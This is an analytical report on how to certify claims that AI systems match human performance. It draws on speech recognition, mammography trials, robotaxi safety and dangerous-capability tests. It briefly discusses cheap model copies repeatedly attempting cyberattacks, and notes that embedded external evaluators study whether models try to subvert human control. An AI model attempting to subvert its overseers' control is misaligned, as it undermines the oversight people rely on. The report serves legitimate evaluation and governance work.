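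An AI system can be dangerous without matching an expert, because it works fast, costs little and can run in thousands of copies. Suppose an expert succeeds at some kind of cyberattack half of the time and a model succeeds only 1% of the time, which is far below human level. If 300 copies of the model each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A test that rules out danger based on the average success rate would miss this. ExploitBench uses a more suitable rule, giving a model full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts produces a complete attack.

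The argument is strongest where failed attempts take little time or money and a program can recognise success, as with many attacks on software. It is much weaker for laboratory work, where each failure uses up materials and perhaps weeks of someone's time, and a novice may not be able to tell which of 300 suggestions was the good one.

Both companies already use speed and cost in some of their thresholds. Anthropic would count its research threshold as met if a model could replace its researchers for at most five times what they cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that probably included automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If AI training normally became nine times as effective in a year, it would have to become about 81 times as effective. A model could meet the second criterion by speeding up research enormously, even if it couldn't do any one researcher's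 whole job.

But the speed of progress is a late signal. OpenAI calls its own measure of speed, a generation of improvement in a fifth of the usual time, a "lagging" indicator, and the arrival of a superhuman research agent a "leading" one. By the time a company has measured several months of accelerated progress, the models it was worried about are already at work. The cause of the acceleration is also hard to establish, since the company may have hired more people or bought more computers. Testers can compare a model with a research engineer before progress speeds up.

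Human comparisons are also useful because a shortage of skilled people limits some threats. If only a few hundred specialists could develop a certain kind of weapon, a model that can do the work of one of them removes an obstacle that has protected everyone else. Comparing the model with a specialist describes that change better than any measure of speed or cost.

Whether a test for dangerous capabilities needs a human baseline depends mainly on whether testers can safely observe the harmful act itself. In cybersecurity, they can let the model attack a copy of a real system that they control. Once OpenAI had watched Astra break into a hardened browser, it did not need to know how the model compared with a professional hacker. In biology, nobody should run the equivalent experiment, so testers have to use safer substitutes, such as a virology quiz. A score of 56% on that quiz means very little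 without virologists' scores for comparison. This makes the human baseline hard to replace in biology, and an error in it can delay safeguards that a model already needs.

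## What a certificate should require

A buyer who reads that an AI system performs "at human level" usually can't tell which of the five premises anyone has tested. A certificate would state the evidence for each premise and limit the claim to what that evidence supports.

Researchers have already proposed many of the parts of such a certificate. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark, including that developers should define the ability they are testing, explain how to interpret the score and include a human performance level. That last criterion would not have settled the Switchboard dispute, because Microsoft and IBM each reported a human level. Burnell and colleagues also recommend that people and machine get the same instructions, answer format and tools, and that an independent third party audit the tasks and results. They would test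 the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts of a modern system are hard to separate. Model cards, a reporting format that Google researchers proposed in 2019, should include results broken down by group. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), based on a review of 52 papers, is a broader format that covers a test from design to maintenance.

In the table, "inference" marks a requirement that follows from the failures of earlier tests rather than from one of these proposals.

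| Premise | What the certificate should state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The human baseline is fair | Who the people were, how many took part, how testers recruited and paid them, and what time, tools and help they had | Burnell and colleagues; the STREAM standard; pay is an inference |
| The reference answers are good enough | Who audited the answer key, what share they found wrong, and how often competent people disagree | Audit: Burnell and colleagues; the two figures are an inference |
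| The scores are close enough | An equivalence margin fixed before the test, the confidence interval, and a separate count of serious errors | Margin: medical trials; serious errors are an inference |
| The test covers the task | Which cases belong to the task, how testers sampled them, what they left out, and results by category | Definition: *BetterBench*; the list of omissions is an inference |
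| The result holds in use | The exact version, settings and tools, results by group of users, and an expiry date | System: Burnell and colleagues; groups: model cards; expiry is an inference |

The developer should deposit the margin and the analysis plan with an outside body before anyone runs the test. Otherwise a reader has only the developer's word that it chose the margin first. The certificate should also record inconclusive results, since a developer could otherwise repeat small tests until one came out well and publish only that one.

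### Wording that matches the evidence

Few developers could afford to meet every requirement in full, and they wouldn't have to for a modest claim. The certificate could have five standard wordings, each requiring its own evidence as well as all the evidence for the wordings above it.

| Wording | Additional evidence |
|---|---|
| "Matched these people on this test" | Both sides' scores under stated conditions, a margin fixed in advance, and the exact system |
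| "Matched this profession on this test" | A sample of the profession large enough to generalise from, and an audited answer key |
| "Does this task as well as this profession" | A representative sample of the task's cases, with serious errors and results by category and group |
| "Does this task as well as the service it would replace, in this setting" | A trial in the place of use, against the usual staff with their usual tools and checks |
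| "Performs this job as well as its practitioners" | Months of work across all the job's duties, including those that nobody wrote down, judged by its outcomes |

Certifying that a system matches a profession, rather than particular people, mostly requires testing more people. With IBM's three transcribers, the average human error rate on CallHome is uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points either way. If other transcribers vary as much as those three, testing only seven would reduce that to about half a point, though they would have to come from the profession at large.

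The jump from a task to a job is much larger. An accountant, for example, also calls clients about invoices that make no sense. Mercor's study of twelve accountants didn't test that kind of work, so it could support "outperformed these people on this test" but not a claim about the job.

Burnell and colleagues warn that tests of general abilities can't replace testing a system on its intended work. They also point out that a correct answer can come too late to be useful, so a trial where the system will be used should also measure speed.

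### A certificate for Microsoft's 2016 result

The published evidence is detailed enough to fill in most of a certificate for the system that started the dispute.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Transcribing English telephone calls, already cut into utterances, one side of the call at a time |
| System | A research system that combined the output of many recognisers, with settings chosen on a different set of calls, from 2002 |
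| People | One commercial vendor's transcribers on an ordinary working week, with a second person correcting the first; number not stated |
| Conditions | The same audio fragments as the machine, without the other side of the call |
| Reference answers | The official NIST transcripts, unaudited; a linguist later found many errors in the Switchboard half |
| Equivalence margin | None fixed in advance |
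| Switchboard | Machine 5.8%, people 5.9%; the difference is uncertain by about 0.8 points |
| CallHome | Machine 11.0%, people 11.3%; the difference is uncertain by about 1.4 points |
| Serious errors | Lists of the most frequent errors, but no weights |
| Groups | No results by accent, age or gender |
| Left out | Meetings, distant microphones, noisy rooms and other languages |
| Independent check | None before the announcement |
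| Expiry | None stated; at the latest, when Microsoft replaced the system in August 2017 |

The entry for the system matters to a buyer because it can help show whether the system tested is practical to use. Xiong and colleagues report that the main types of recogniser in their combination each took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as the recording itself to produce a first transcript, even on a graphics processor. Running many of them, then rescoring and merging the results, was reasonable in a laboratory but would have been slow and costly as a live service.

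Microsoft did submit the vendor's transcripts to the Linguistic Data Consortium for publication, so that other researchers could examine the human side of the comparison as well as the machine's. A certificate should require the same disclosure.

Because no margin was fixed in advance, the result doesn't quite support even the claim that the system "matched these people on this test". Microsoft could truthfully have said, "On telephone calls by 80 speakers, our research system made about as many errors as the transcription vendor we use every week." Instead, it announced that a computer could recognise the words in a conversation "as well as a person would". IBM's measurement would not have contradicted the narrower statement, because that statement specifies which transcribers the system was compared with.

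### Breast screening

Medicine has the most developed method for showing that a machine reads images as well as doctors do. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, a Stockholm hospital added an AI system as a third reader for 55,581 women. All three readers assessed every woman's images, so the researchers could work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found. They had agreed beforehand to accept a combination if it found at most 15% fewer cancers than two radiologists did.

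| Readers | Cancers found | Compared with two radiologists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | – |
| One radiologist and the AI system | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) |
| The AI system alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |

The AI system alone passed easily, since the interval rules out a loss of more than 7%. But people still took part, because radiologists discussed every case the system flagged.

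This trial avoided several problems with the speech tests. Its baseline was the service the hospital already ran, with two readers and a discussion. The women were ordinary screening participants rather than selected cases. The trial used biopsies, rather than another radiologist's opinion, to determine whether a woman had cancer.

But doctors did further tests only on women recalled after the discussion, so a cancer that every reader missed was not counted as an error. The larger MASAI trial addressed this by following participants for two years and counting interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next. It randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support, in which the system sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. There were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI support and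 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, entirely below the trial's preset limit of 1.20.

MASAI supports a claim about radiologists working with this system, in this programme. It doesn't show that the system could work alone. The choice of margin is also a value judgment. A 20% increase would have meant about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, and statistics can't determine whether saving radiologists' time justifies that. Women who attend screening have at least as much right to a say in the choice as hospitals and manufacturers do.

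The other difficulty is that software can change before a trial's results are out. MASAI began in 2021 and published its interval cancer results in 2026, by which time a manufacturer could have updated its software more than once. US regulators now let medical device manufacturers get certain future updates approved in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. This helps with small changes, but a new model would still need new evidence.

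### Driverless cars

Researchers compare the crash rates per mile of driverless cars and human drivers, because driving has no set of correct answers to grade against. The comparison only works if both drive in similar places.

Suppose human drivers in a city have two injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre. They do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, so their overall rate is 2.8. A robotaxi firm does 75% of its driving in the centre. On that mix of roads, human drivers would have 5.0 crashes per million miles (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6). If the firm's cars have 4.0, they look worse than the average human driver but are safer than human drivers would be on the same mix of roads.

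Researchers at Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, make this kind of adjustment. They take human crash records from the areas where Waymo operates, leave out motorways if its cars don't use them, and weight each district by how much the cars drive there. They also have to allow for unreported crashes. The US road safety agency estimates that police records miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that cause injuries. A robotaxi records every bump, so a simple count would make it look worse by comparison. Crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags are more likely to be reported, so they give a fairer comparison.

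In 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, the company's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would have expected from human drivers. The interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes, but even the lower end is a substantial reduction. Deaths are rarer still, and in 2016 two RAND researchers, Kalra and Paddock, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of US drivers.

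These comparisons measure the outcome people care about, in ordinary traffic, over far more cases than any benchmark contains. Companies must report serious crashes to the regulator, so outsiders can check part of the evidence. But data on how many miles the cars drove, and where, still come largely from the companies.

The human baseline is debatable because it includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for judging whether robotaxis would reduce injuries on the road, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver needs a different comparison. The company also updated its software during those millions of miles, so the result describes a series of versions and may not hold for the latest. And crash rates don't measure the whole job, which includes getting out of the way of a fire engine and noticing that a passenger is ill.

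### Who should check the evidence

Most published results have only one source. Reuel and colleagues collected more than 100,000 test results on 5,816 models for *Evaluation Cards* and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Some of these differences presumably came from unrecorded settings, because 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as how the testers had prompted the model.

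The cards also trace each score to the part of the benchmark it came from. In one example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced portion of a 500-question version. A parity certificate would need the same detail for the human score, so that a reader could see whether people had answered the same questions.

A card can show that information is missing, but outsiders need the individual questions and answers to find mistakes in the answer key. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes publishing each item along with the test conditions, the model's response and its score. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. A parity certificate should also include each human participant's answers, without names. The main objection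 is that publishing test items lets future models train on them. A certifier could keep the items private while the test is in use, give an auditor full access, and publish everything once the test is retired.

Someone other than the developer should certify the system, because the developer gains from a favourable result. The certifier should recruit the people, hold the private items and keep the record of the margins that were fixed in advance. A certifier that developers choose and pay also has a reason to be lenient, since it will want their business again. A regulator could reduce this incentive by assigning certifiers from an approved list and collecting the fees itself.

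### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have recently let outside evaluators work on their premises. These evaluators assess risks rather than claims of human-level performance, but the terms of their work show what an independent certifier would have to negotiate.

A parity certificate should be based on tests of the released version of a model, since that is the version customers will use. There is good reason to admit evaluators earlier when the question is whether a model is dangerous. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally.

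Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had employee-like access to the company. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that it can require the six evaluators to redact certain sensitive findings. These terms are better than the previous ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk report for METR under the older terms, the company could have blocked publication, though it redacted nothing.

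The first results under the new access came on 5 November. One concerned how far AI speeds up the company's own research, a question close to a human comparison. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion without the company's private data.

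METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of its reasoning. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with four developers, says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

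OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of reviewing the company's internal tests.

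*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms for Apollo. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

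In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

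A certificate of human-level performance should need much less secrecy than the details of how a company trains its models. Those details could help a competitor, but the number of transcribers, the time they had and the share of wrong answers in the answer key would hardly help one. If a developer insists on redacting an item the certificate depends on, the certifier should use weaker wording or refuse to certify.

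### Objections

A certifier can use one human baseline to judge many models. This matters because baselines are slow and expensive to collect, and developers release new models every few months. If every model needed a new baseline, a certificate might be out of date before the baseline was finished. IBM measured its transcribers once, and developers compared systems with those results in 2017, 2020 and 2021. A certifier could do the same with a private set of questions, retesting people only when their tools or working methods changed.

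The objection is more serious for long tasks. If ten people each attempted a hundred 40-hour tasks, they would need 40,000 hours in total, or about 20 working years. Certifiers could reduce this by giving each person only a few of the tasks, but claims about week-long work will probably remain weaker than claims about transcription for some time. Developers can still publish such results if they word their claims narrowly.

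People can still provide a useful baseline where models far exceed them. In one sense a large gap makes certification easier, because it takes fewer people to show it. Twelve accountants were enough to show that a model was better at Mercor's exercises. But when people can't tell whether the model's answers are right, the certificate needs a source of truth other than human opinion, such as an experiment or a program that checks a mathematical proof.

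A certificate can also require a fixed minimum instead of human parity. In 2018, US regulators authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. It had to show that it caught more than 85% of cases and correctly cleared more than 82.5% of patients without the disease, and it achieved 87% and 91%. With a minimum like this, patients know how accurate to expect the system to be, but not whether it is better than a doctor.

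Strict standards could also create a safety risk by delaying the recognition of real abilities. If the public took "uncertified" to mean "incapable", a model might become dangerous while certifiers were still arguing about its baseline. Stronger safeguards should therefore never depend on a certificate, because the burden of proof there is to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. METR reported that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold without needing proof that they had.

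Delay has drawbacks even for harmless systems, since patients lose out if a better mammogram reader waits five years for approval. Certificates with graded wording can shorten the wait. The MASAI researchers published results on cancer detection in 2023, long before they could report interval cancers, and those results could have supported a provisional certificate with a short expiry date.

Finally, people never have to pass such tests. A new radiologist doesn't have to prove non-inferiority to colleagues, and court reporters can qualify without transcribing any nonstandard dialect. Some of this is a fair criticism of how professions examine their members, and a good certificate would include the human scores too, so that readers could see these weaknesses.

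An examination can be short for a person because we already know a lot about people in general. Someone who can write complex software can almost certainly see whether two more books will fit on a shelf, but GPT-6 Astra could only write the software. The harm from a weak radiologist is also limited to one hospital's patients, and colleagues may notice the problem, but a fault in a widely used model can simultaneously affect every hospital that has installed it.
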